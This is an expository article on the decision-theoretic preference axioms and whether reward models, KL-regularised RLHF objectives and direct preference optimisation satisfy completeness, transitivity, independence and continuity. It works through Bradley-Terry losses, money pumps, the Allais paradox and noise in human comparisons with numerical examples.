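# Preference axioms as training objectives: can loss functions encode completeness, transitivity and independence?

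## Preference axioms and where training can impose them

Preference axioms are conditions that decision theorists place on the preferences of a rational agent. The best known are completeness (the agent can compare any two options), transitivity (its comparisons never run in a circle) and independence (its preference between two gambles stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third). An agent that meets the whole set of axioms behaves as if it were maximising a single number. Economists and philosophers developed the axioms with people in mind, but they also bear on AI systems, because developers train these systems on human preferences and then let them recommend, rank and choose. Some researchers try to make trained systems obey the axioms, while others try to train systems that deliberately violate completeness.

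### The axioms

A preference relation specifies, for pairs of options, which one is at least as good as the other for a given agent. The agent strictly prefers A to B when A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, and is indifferent between them when each is at least as good as the other. An option may be a definite thing, such as an apple, or a lottery, which assigns a probability to each of a set of outcomes. Below, pA + (1 − p)C stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

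Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rests on four axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate them with fruit and chocolate:

- *Completeness*: for any A and B, A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both. Someone who likes an apple and a banana equally well satisfies this; someone with no view on the matter does not.
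- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Whoever ranks apple over banana and banana over chocolate must rank apple over chocolate.
- *Independence*: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
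- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. For some weighting of the coin, a flip for an apple or chocolate is worth precisely one banana.

People with ordinary tastes can easily violate independence and continuity. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Mixing each option in the first choice with a one-third chance of getting nothing produces the second choice, so independence rules out holding both preferences. Continuity fails for anyone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar.

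### Indifference and incomparability

An agent that will take either of two options, A or B, may be indifferent between them, or it may have no preference of any kind. A single choice does not reveal which. The usual test is to improve one option slightly, for example by adding a dollar to A. If the agent was indifferent between A and B, it must strictly prefer A with the dollar to B, because it strictly prefers A with the dollar to A alone. If it will still take either option, it was not indifferent. A and B are then incomparable for it, and its preferences are incomplete.

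The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the small-improvement argument to Leonard Savage's 1954 work, which hints at it, and Duncan Luce's 1958 work, which gives a full version. In its best-known example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person is choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career would not decide the matter.

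The test assumes transitivity when it moves from "A with the dollar beats A" to "A with the dollar beats B". Someone who doubts transitivity can describe the same behaviour as indifference. Gustafsson discusses such a case, in which a traveller is torn between free trips to Austin and Boston, and stays torn when the Boston trip costs $1. Philosophers also disagree about what the test detects. Several hold that in Raz's example either one career is better or the two are equal, but it is vague which of these is true.

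Completeness is the axiom that theorists defend least confidently as a requirement of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but does not require it to have a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the gaps can be filled without violating the other axioms.

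### What a representation theorem states

A representation theorem states that a preference relation satisfies certain axioms if and only if some utility function represents it. For a finite set of options, the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* give these axioms as completeness and transitivity. In this case, a utility function u represents the relation if, for any options A and B, A is at least as good as B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B).

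The proof is short enough to give. Let u(A) be the number of options that A is at least as good as, counting A itself. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything on B's list, so u(A) ≥ u(B). If A is not at least as good as B, completeness makes B strictly better; B's list then contains everything on A's list and also B itself, so u(B) > u(A). In the other direction, any two numbers can be compared and "greater than or equal to" never runs in a circle, so a ranking read off from numbers has to be complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers carries meaning here. Doubling or cubing them all changes nothing. (With infinitely many options a utility function may fail to exist even when both axioms hold.)

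For lotteries the corresponding result is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and it needs all four axioms. They hold if and only if there is a function u that ranks lotteries correctly and for which the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes:

u(pA + (1 − p)C) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C)

Such a u is fixed up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, so differences between utilities can now be compared. The formula also shows that no assignment of utilities fits both of the gambler's preferences above. With the utility of getting nothing set at 0, the first preference requires u($1M) > ½·u($3M). Multiplying both sides by ⅔ gives ⅔·u($1M) > ⅓·u($3M), which contradicts the second preference.

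None of this shows that an agent who violates an axiom is worse off for it. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that a representation theorem by itself contains no claim about exploitation or about choosing a worse course of action when a better one was available, so those claims need a separate argument.

### The money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. Gustafsson retells the first published example, from 1955. A professor has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). He would rather have A than an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because A carries more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason he would rather have B than an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But he would rather have C than A, since the difference in pay is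 now large. His preferences form a cycle, and the dean charges for each swap:

| Trade | Price | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up A, gets C | $20 | $20 |
| Gives up C, gets B | $20 | $40 |
| Gives up B, gets A | $20 | $60 |

The professor holds the contract he began with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that this argument assumes that the options can be combined with money and that the agent will always pay some price above zero for each preferred swap, whatever has happened so far.

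A good reply to this simple version is that a professor who knows the dean's whole plan can avoid being exploited by reasoning backwards from its end. In the simplest case, only the final trade has a fee. He foresees that once he holds B, he will pay to get A back. Swapping C for B therefore means ending up with A minus the fee, which he likes less than C. So he takes the first trade, refuses the second, and keeps C.

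Gustafsson's repair is to ask for the money first. The agent holds A and knows in advance that it will get up to three offers, ending when it accepts one. The first is to keep A for a small fee, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. At the last offer the agent would take C. At the second it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first it is therefore choosing between A minus the fee and B, and it pays because it prefers A to B by more than the fee. Foresight leads the agent to pay, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

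The one remaining way for an agent with cyclic preferences to avoid the money pump is to resolve in advance to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan. Gustafsson objects that the agent must then act against the preferences it has at the moment of choice. People who accept that will find the pump less worrying, but the argument against cycles is still the strongest money-pump argument. Similar arguments for completeness need more premises.

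### Labels, reward model and policy

Developers commonly train a language model on comparisons in two stages. First, people read a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the one they think better. The developer fits a reward model to these verdicts, usually with a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference of their scores. Then the developer adjusts the language model itself so that its responses earn high scores. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the goal of this second stage as choosing the model's parameters θ so as to maximise

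Σₓ E[ REWARD(x, ŷ) ]

where x runs over the training prompts and ŷ is a response that the model generates to x. The result of this stage is the policy, the system that users meet.

Three things might obey or violate an axiom: the human labels, the reward model and the policy. The human labels are a finite set of judgments, often from many people. They can contain cycles, and they leave most pairs unjudged, which is not the same as judging them incomparable. The reward model is a function that gives a score to any response, including responses no person has seen. The policy produces text rather than scores, so a researcher who wants to know its preferences has to offer it options and infer those preferences from its choices.

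If one of the three complies with the axioms, the next may still violate them. A reward model that gives each response to a prompt a single score cannot rank those responses in a cycle, even if the labels it was trained on contain many cycles. A policy trained on those scores may still choose in a cycle when asked to compare A with B, B with C and C with A, because training rewarded it for writing good responses and may never have included such comparisons. Only a test of the policy's own choices can show whether it complies. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) run such a test for all four axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*, because their later experiments on how language models decide rely on the models having coherent preferences.

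Applying an axiom to a new object can also change its meaning. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) restates the classical axioms for a model's choice probabilities, and stresses that the architecture does not guarantee them. Its index of completeness is the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered. This is a sensible check that the model is answering the question, but a model that chose by coin toss would get a perfect score, whether it was indifferent, unable to compare the options, or simply random. Detecting incomparability would require something like the small-improvement test.

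### Four ways to impose an axiom

A developer can build the axiom into the model, so that no setting of the parameters violates it. She can add a loss penalty that grows with the size of the violation. She can restrict training to parameter settings that satisfy the axiom. Or she can filter the data, for example by discarding labels that form a cycle.

Pres and colleagues give a common notation that covers the penalty and the constraint. Let φ be a function that looks at several of the model's answers together and returns 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. For transitivity, the inputs could be the three questions "A or B?", "B or C?" and "A or C?", with φ = −1 whenever the answers make a cycle. Training with a penalty then maximises

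L(θ) + λ·E[φ]

where L is the ordinary training objective, written here as something to make large, and λ sets how much consistency counts against it. A hard constraint maximises L alone, but only over parameters for which the consistency condition holds exactly. The ordinary objective has to stay in either way. A reward model that gave every response the same score would satisfy all four axioms, since total indifference is perfectly coherent, and it would be useless.

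Building a rule into a model can give very different results from penalising violations of it. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compares the two approaches for logical rules. One system applies the rule inside the prediction step, so its outputs always satisfy the rule. The other uses a penalty called semantic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to outputs obeying the rule. With the penalty, consistency (the share of predictions that obey the rule) rarely reached 1. On the hardest tasks, it was 0.21 to 0.22 for one family of visual logic puzzles and 0.23 to 0.42 for sudoku. Transitivity over three answers is a much simpler rule than sudoku, so these figures don't predict how well a penalty would work for preferences. They do show that a model trained with a penalty throughout can still break the rule in most of its outputs.

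Pres and colleagues note that building hand-designed structure into a network's architecture has often brought small gains compared with using more data and larger models, and that general architectures have often made such structure obsolete. Building in an axiom also requires knowing how to write it into the form of the model, which is harder for a language model that answers in free text than for a function that returns a score.

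An axiom covers every option, but all the methods that work through examples compute their loss only on the examples they draw. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) has the same difficulty in a neighbouring problem, training a model to give probabilities that agree with one another. Its consistency penalty counts a constraint only when all the questions that the constraint links appear in the same batch, the small group of examples processed in one training step. If one question is missing, the violation adds nothing to the loss at that step.

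The same arithmetic applies to preferences. A thousand responses to one prompt make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, each of which could violate transitivity. If a developer had labels for every pair and drew batches of 512 at random, fewer than one batch in five would contain all three comparisons of any triple. She can fix that by building batches around triples, but she cannot list all the responses a language model might give or, for independence, all the lotteries over them and all the proportions in which to mix them. The penalty and the filter don't cover the cases she leaves out, so the model's compliance there depends on how it generalises.

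## Axioms that ordinary reward training already builds in

A standard reward model satisfies completeness and transitivity because it gives each response a single numerical score. Both properties hold for every response, including those nobody labelled. If a developer then trains a policy to maximise the expected score, the objective also satisfies independence and continuity. But the policy itself can lack these properties.

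### The Bradley-Terry loss

Write r(x, A) for the score that a reward model gives to response A to prompt x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The gap between two scores, r(x, A) − r(x, B), is the natural logarithm of the odds that A beats B. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that A wins, a gap of 1 to 73% and a gap of 2 to 88%.

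To fit the scores, the developer looks for those that make the recorded labels most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor σ(winner's score − loser's score) for each comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

Loss = −(1/n) Σ ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

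A comparison adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the training loss if the two scores are equal, 0.313 if the winner is ahead by 1, and 1.313 if it is behind by 1. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong result.

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to all the scores therefore does not change the loss. The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next, so the developer cannot tell from comparisons between responses to the same prompt whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

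### One number for each response

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a numerical score, so its ranking of the responses is complete and transitive, as with any utility function. This is true regardless of the labels and the loss, so even a reward model with random, untrained weights satisfies both axioms.

A penalty for cycles would have no effect here, because no setting of the parameters produces a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) treats this as a defect and describes models that can represent cycles because they score two responses jointly.

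Completeness comes at a price of its own. A person who cannot compare two responses has no way to express this to a model that gives each one a number. If the two scores are equal, any edit that raises A's score at all puts A ahead of B, which is how indifference behaves under the small-improvement test. If the scores differ, the model has a strict preference that the person lacks. (A model with a set of scores for each response, in place of a single one, could leave the pair incomparable.)

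### What the loss does with a cycle

Suppose that people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and C over A 60% of the time, and that the dataset has equally many comparisons of each pair. Let q be the winning share, here 0.6, and let d be the score gap in favour of the usual winner of a pair. The average loss on that pair is

q·ln(1 + e^(−d)) + (1 − q)·ln(1 + e^d) = ln(1 + e^(−d)) + (1 − q)·d

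The three gaps around the cycle add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The terms (1 − q)·d therefore cancel, and the average loss over all comparisons is the average of ln(1 + e^(−d)) over the three pairs. That function is convex, so for a fixed sum of gaps the average is smallest when the gaps are equal. Since the gaps sum to zero, they must then all be zero, so the best scores are r(A) = r(B) = r(C), with a loss of ln 2 per comparison.

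The winning share q has dropped out of the calculation. Whatever scores the model gives the three responses, its loss is the same for a 60% cycle as for a 90% one. A model that was free to learn a separate probability for each pair would do better in both cases, with a loss of −q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q):

| Each option beats the next | Best loss with one score per response | Best loss with one probability per pair | Difference |
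|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 90% of the time | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

In the second row, people have strong and predictable preferences, but the reward model gives the three responses equal scores. A developer who looks only at the scores can't distinguish this from real indifference. The high loss doesn't help by itself, because coin-toss labels also give a loss of 0.693. She would need repeated labels for the same pairs to see that the labels are predictable and that her model fails to predict them. For the 60% cycle, she would also need enough labels to detect a difference of 0.020.

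Pukdee and colleagues prove the general result behind this example. The Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between people's choice rates and the model's, with each pair weighted by its frequency in the data. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. When no scores fit the data exactly, training therefore moves toward the closest fit, which depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to have labelled.

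### Transitive data that no scores fit

The Bradley-Terry model requires much more than the absence of cycles. Xing (2026) states in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that scores can reproduce a set of choice rates if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The log-odds add up to 1.22 in the 60% cycle and 6.59 in the 90% cycle.

Transitive preferences can also fail this condition. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for each pair. The model multiplies these odds, so A must beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. (Strong stochastic transitivity, a weaker condition, requires only 60% or more.) If people choose A over C 60% of the time, or 95%, no scores match all three rates.

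The forced compromise can put the responses in the wrong order. In an example of Xing's, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. A wins more often than not against both B and C, and there is no cycle, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B above A. When the data contain every pair equally often, setting the derivative of the loss to zero makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so the scores rank responses by total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 120 in total and B wins 128, because B beats C so often. Xing suggests that rates like these could arise because some differences in quality are easier to notice than others, in which case a rate close to 50% may mean that people overlooked a large difference.

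Xing measured this loss in practice using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and exceed 3.5% only one time in twenty, so a single score per model does not fully explain the votes. But the misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise, compared with 0.029 for the 60% cycle above. The result also weakens to the edge of statistical significance if ties count as half a win. And because the votes pool many people and prompts, the misfit could come from the pooling even if every individual is consistent.

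### Why expected reward implies independence and continuity

A policy that answers at random is a lottery over responses. If it gives response y with probability π(y), its expected reward is V(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y), and V takes the average whenever someone mixes two policies:

V(pA + (1 − p)C) = p·V(A) + (1 − p)·V(C)

Subtract the corresponding line for B, and the terms in C cancel:

V(pA + (1 − p)C) − V(pB + (1 − p)C) = p·(V(A) − V(B))

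Since p is positive, the two sides have the same sign, as independence requires. Continuity holds because some mixture of A and C has the same expected reward as B. If the expected rewards of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, that mixture is two parts A to one part C.

The training objective satisfies all four axioms of expected utility theory, but how it treats risk doesn't come from the labels. A Bradley-Terry gap measures how reliably people choose one response over another, while the objective uses it as a measure of how much better the response is. Suppose people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, so that the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The objective then gives the same value to B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, although no labeler had to consider a coin toss. The labelers might all regard C as a disaster and give up almost anything to avoid it, but the reward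 model would have the same scores as long as their choices between pairs stayed at 73%.

An objective of this form also does not reward variety. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves that the best policy gives the top-scoring response with probability one, because an average of scores cannot exceed the highest score and equals it when all the probability is on that response. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and stress that a perfect reward function would not prevent it. They cite repetitive or less fluent output in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks.

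### Rewards that accumulate over time

So far the policy has given one response and received one score. An agent that acts over many steps usually receives a reward at each step and maximises the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that anything we might mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising such a total. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling and colleagues, identifies the exact conditions a set of preferences must meet for this to be possible.

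The options are lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. If preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms, each history h has a utility u(h). The reward for each step can then be defined as the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action.

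For a Markov reward the preferences must meet one more condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step and let "t, A" mean that t comes first and A follows. The condition says that for each t there is a number γ between 0 and 1 such that, for any A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

[1/(1 + γ)]·(t, A) + [γ/(1 + γ)]·B  and  [1/(1 + γ)]·(t, B) + [γ/(1 + γ)]·A

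In terms of utility, this means u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ·(u(A) − u(B)), so putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ. With γ = 1, an agent facing a fair coin toss between A and B does not care which of them has the extra step in front, even if it much prefers A to B.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for which

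u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

One half of the proof takes B to be the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) to be the utility of the step t by itself, which turns the fifth condition into the formula. The other half applies the formula to two histories that begin with the same step and subtracts one equation from the other.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out two linking assumptions in the result. The first is that preferring one policy to another means preferring its histories at all times after some point. The second is that a reward expresses those preferences when ranking the policies by expected total reward gives the same order. Both are reasonable, though Abel and Ho describe the first as only one natural view among others.

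### What fails without each condition

Without completeness or transitivity no utility function can exist. The other failures are less obvious.

*Independence* fails for an agent that maximises one quantity subject to a limit on the average of another. Bowling and colleagues give an example from constrained decision problems, and the same effect appears with simple numbers. Suppose an agent maximises expected profit, provided that its expected safety margin is not negative. Option A has profit 5 and margin 0, B has profit 10 and margin −1, and C has profit 0 and margin 1. The agent prefers A to B, since B breaks the limit. If each is mixed half and half with C, the preference reverses. The mixture with B is now allowed, because C's margin offsets B's, and its profit of 5 beats the 2.5 from the mixture with A. No single reward reproduces these preferences, however heavily it weights safety.

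*Continuity* fails when one aim takes absolute priority. Bowling and colleagues discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designer wanted any reduction in crash risk, however small, to outweigh any amount of time saved, there would be no break-even point between the two and no exchange rate to write into a reward. The mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and obtained utilities with several components. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a framework of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which an agent compares rewards in order of priority.

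*Temporal γ-indifference* fails when the value of a step depends on earlier ones. For example, in a world with two states and two actions, a designer might accept exactly those policies that act differently in the two states. Whether the second action is good then depends on the first, so no Markov reward separates the acceptable policies from the rest. Abel and Ho restate an earlier theorem that every finite environment of the standard type has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can separate from the others. In this example, including the agent's earlier action in the state solves the problem.

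Some preferences violate the axioms even when the agent has memory. Bowling and colleagues also consider an agent that dislikes variance in its total reward. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1, and if it dislikes variance enough, it chooses the opposite of what it got. They attribute the failure to the fifth condition, and an agent that remembers the first reward can learn this behaviour from an ordinary reward. But the preference behind the behaviour also violates independence. Suppose the agent values a lottery at its mean minus its variance. It prefers 10 to 0, so by independence it should prefer a coin toss between 10 and 0 to getting 0 for certain. But the coin toss has mean 5 and variance 25, so the agent values it at −20 and prefers the certain 0.

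Another of their cases concerns states that the agent never reaches. A designer may prefer a policy that would act well in such a state to one that would act badly there. Both policies produce the same histories and so earn the same reward. The linking assumption therefore rules out this preference, though a cautious designer might well have it.

The fifth condition is irrelevant to a language model that writes one answer and receives one score at the end, but it becomes important when developers train agents on long tasks and reward the separate steps.

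### A choice that expected reward cannot express

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, a computer-checked proof of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, calls independence often the most controversial of the axioms and names the Allais paradox as its most famous challenge. The paradox is usually about sums of money, but it applies equally to a developer choosing how an assistant should answer. Suppose that an answer can be useless, adequate or excellent, and that she first compares these policies:

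| Policy | Useless | Adequate | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |

She picks A, because it never lets a user down. Later she considers a much harder kind of question, for which the best available policies are these:

| Policy | Useless | Adequate | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Here she picks D. Most users will get nothing of value either way, and one extra failure in a hundred seems acceptable in exchange for excellent answers.

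If a useless answer scores 0, an adequate one 1 and an excellent one e, policy A beats B when 1 > 0.89 + 0.10e, which means e < 1.1. Policy D beats C when 0.10e > 0.11, which means e > 1.1. Training can therefore favor A and C or B and D, but no value of e makes it favor both A and D. The second table is the first with 89 percentage points moved from adequate to useless in each row, and independence requires that such a shared change not affect the choice.

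She might answer that a useless reply is worse when the user could have counted on an adequate one. If she scores that outcome separately, say at −1, her choices become consistent again. But the reward then depends on what else the policy might have done as well as on the reply, so a reward model whose only inputs are a prompt and a reply cannot compute it. This limitation matters only if her original pair of choices was reasonable rather than a mistake, and decision theorists disagree about that.

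### How the reference-model penalty breaks independence

In practice developers rarely maximise expected reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training:

J(π) = V(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the usual reason for penalizing drift, which is that a policy trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective is plain expected reward again when β = 0.

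V is an average over responses, but the penalty is not, because it contains the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities. Korbak and colleagues show that the penalty can be folded into the reward, and that the new reward for a response then falls as the policy gives that response more often. Each response therefore no longer has a fixed reward, so the argument for independence fails.

Take two responses with scores 1 and 0, a reference model that gives each half the time, and β = 0.5:

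| Policy | Expected score | Penalty | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better response | 1.000 | 0.347 | 0.653 |
| Better response 88% of the time | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.717 |
| Each response half the time | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Always the worse response | 0.000 | 0.347 | −0.347 |

J ranks the first policy, A, above the last one, B. Suppose we mix each of them with A, giving the original policy a weight of 12% and A a weight of 88%. Mixing A with itself leaves A, which scores 0.653, while mixing B with A gives the policy in the second row, which scores 0.717. This reverses the order, which violates independence. J still satisfies completeness and transitivity because it assigns one number to each policy. It also satisfies continuity as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, because J then changes without jumps as the mixture changes.

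The second row is in fact the best possible policy. In general the optimum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) derives the formula and shows that the optimum is unique. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, adds that any other policy falls short of it by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. In the example, the odds of the better response are e^(1/0.5) = e² = 7.4 to 1, or 88% to 12%. The objective rewards closeness to a particular mixture, and the policy it favours chooses at random. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) regards this as a virtue, since real language models also produce varied output.

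The reference model can reverse the reward model's ranking. If it produced the worse response 20 times as often as the better one, the best policy would still produce the worse response 73% of the time. A smaller β would correct this but would give less protection against errors in the scores.

### Where the ranking gets lost on the way to the policy

Some developers skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. The developer rearranges the formula for π* to express the score as r(y) = β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z. She puts this into the Bradley-Terry loss, where Z cancels because it is the same for both responses, and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy then has an implied score for every response, and these scores rank the responses to a prompt completely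 and transitively, just as a reward model's do.

This does not ensure that the policy produces the responses people chose. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, trained six Llama models in this way on a public set of comparisons and measured the responses' scores before and after each training step. Sometimes the chosen response's score fell, and sometimes the rejected response's score rose. They prove, under mild assumptions, that giving a comparison slightly more weight never narrows the gap between the two responses' scores at the new optimum. But both scores can fall, with the lost probability going to some third response that nobody compared with either.

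A more basic gap is that reward training does not force the policy to choose transitively when a user asks it to compare options. "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" are three prompts, and the possible answers to each have their own scores. A reward model can score "A" higher by 1 on the first prompt, "B" higher by 1 on the second and "C" higher by 1 on the third. Its ranking of the answers to each prompt is still complete and transitive. When A, B and C were responses to the same prompt, the three score differences had to add up to zero, but here they belong to different prompts and do not have to. With β = 0.5 and equal reference odds, the best policy gives each of these answers 88% of the time, and its three answers form a cycle in 68% of trials. With β = 0.1 they practically always form a cycle, so training that follows the scores more closely makes the policy more reliably cyclic.

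Random choice produces some cycles even when the scores agree across prompts. If A is ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1 and A ahead of C by 2, the same policy with β = 0.5 still gives cyclic answers about 3% of the time. A researcher who asks each question once cannot tell a chance cycle from a real inconsistency, and has to repeat the questions or read the answer probabilities directly.

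## Noise in human comparisons and what it hides

People often answer the same question differently when they meet it again, so a cycle in their labels is weak evidence that their preferences are cyclic. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model describes a group of labellers perfectly, and that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 69% of the time. A developer collects one label for each pair. The three labels can form a cycle in two ways:

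- A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.31 ≈ 0.11
- B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.69 ≈ 0.11

About 22% of such triples will contain a cycle, close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce. If the true rates are 90%, 90% and 98.8%, which also fit the model, only about 2% will.

Real cycles can look much like those produced by noise. If each option in a triple truly beat the next 60% of the time, and the last beat the first equally often, collecting one label per pair would show a cycle in 28% of such triples. A developer who believed that one triple in twenty was truly cyclic should therefore, after seeing a cycle, raise her estimate of the chance that the cycle is real to only about one in sixteen.

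She can reduce the noise by collecting several labels for each pair and taking the majority:

| Labels per pair | False cycles at 60%, 60%, 69% | False cycles at 90%, 90%, 98.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 19.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 16.4% | under 0.1% |
| 11 | 10.5% | under 0.1% |
| 21 | 5.1% | under 0.1% |

Repeating comparisons reduces false cycles, but it takes more labels when preferences are weak. With 21 labels per pair, or 63 per triple, one in twenty weak triples still shows a false cycle.

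The number of cycles in a dataset is also a poor measure of how far the data are from a ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example with options numbered 0 to 101, where the higher number normally wins. A single wrong label creates one cyclic triple if it has 0 beating 2, but 100 if it has 0 beating 101.

### Transitivity for choice rates

Transitivity is a condition on preferences, but a researcher observes choice rates, so she needs a version of it that applies to rates. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C at least half the time. Three common versions differ in what they then require of A against C:

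- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: A beats C at least half the time.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity*: A beats C at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: A beats C at least as often as the larger of them.

The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one. The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong condition, as does Thurstone's model, its counterpart with normally distributed noise (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*). According to *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023), the moderate condition characterises a more flexible family in which some pairs are easier to compare than others, so a rate depends on more than the difference in utility.

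All of these conditions can fail for someone whose preferences are transitive at every moment. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, her ranking is ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday, so she chooses A over B on two of the three days, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

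If a person's choices come from a changing mixture of strict rankings like this, the rates must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

A mixture of rankings can produce the rates only if the inequality holds for every ordering of every three options. With up to five options, this condition is also sufficient. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) point out in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model do not imply each other.

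| A over B | B over C | A over C | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 90% | 60% | 70% | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | fails | fails | holds | fails |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | fails | fails | fails | fails |

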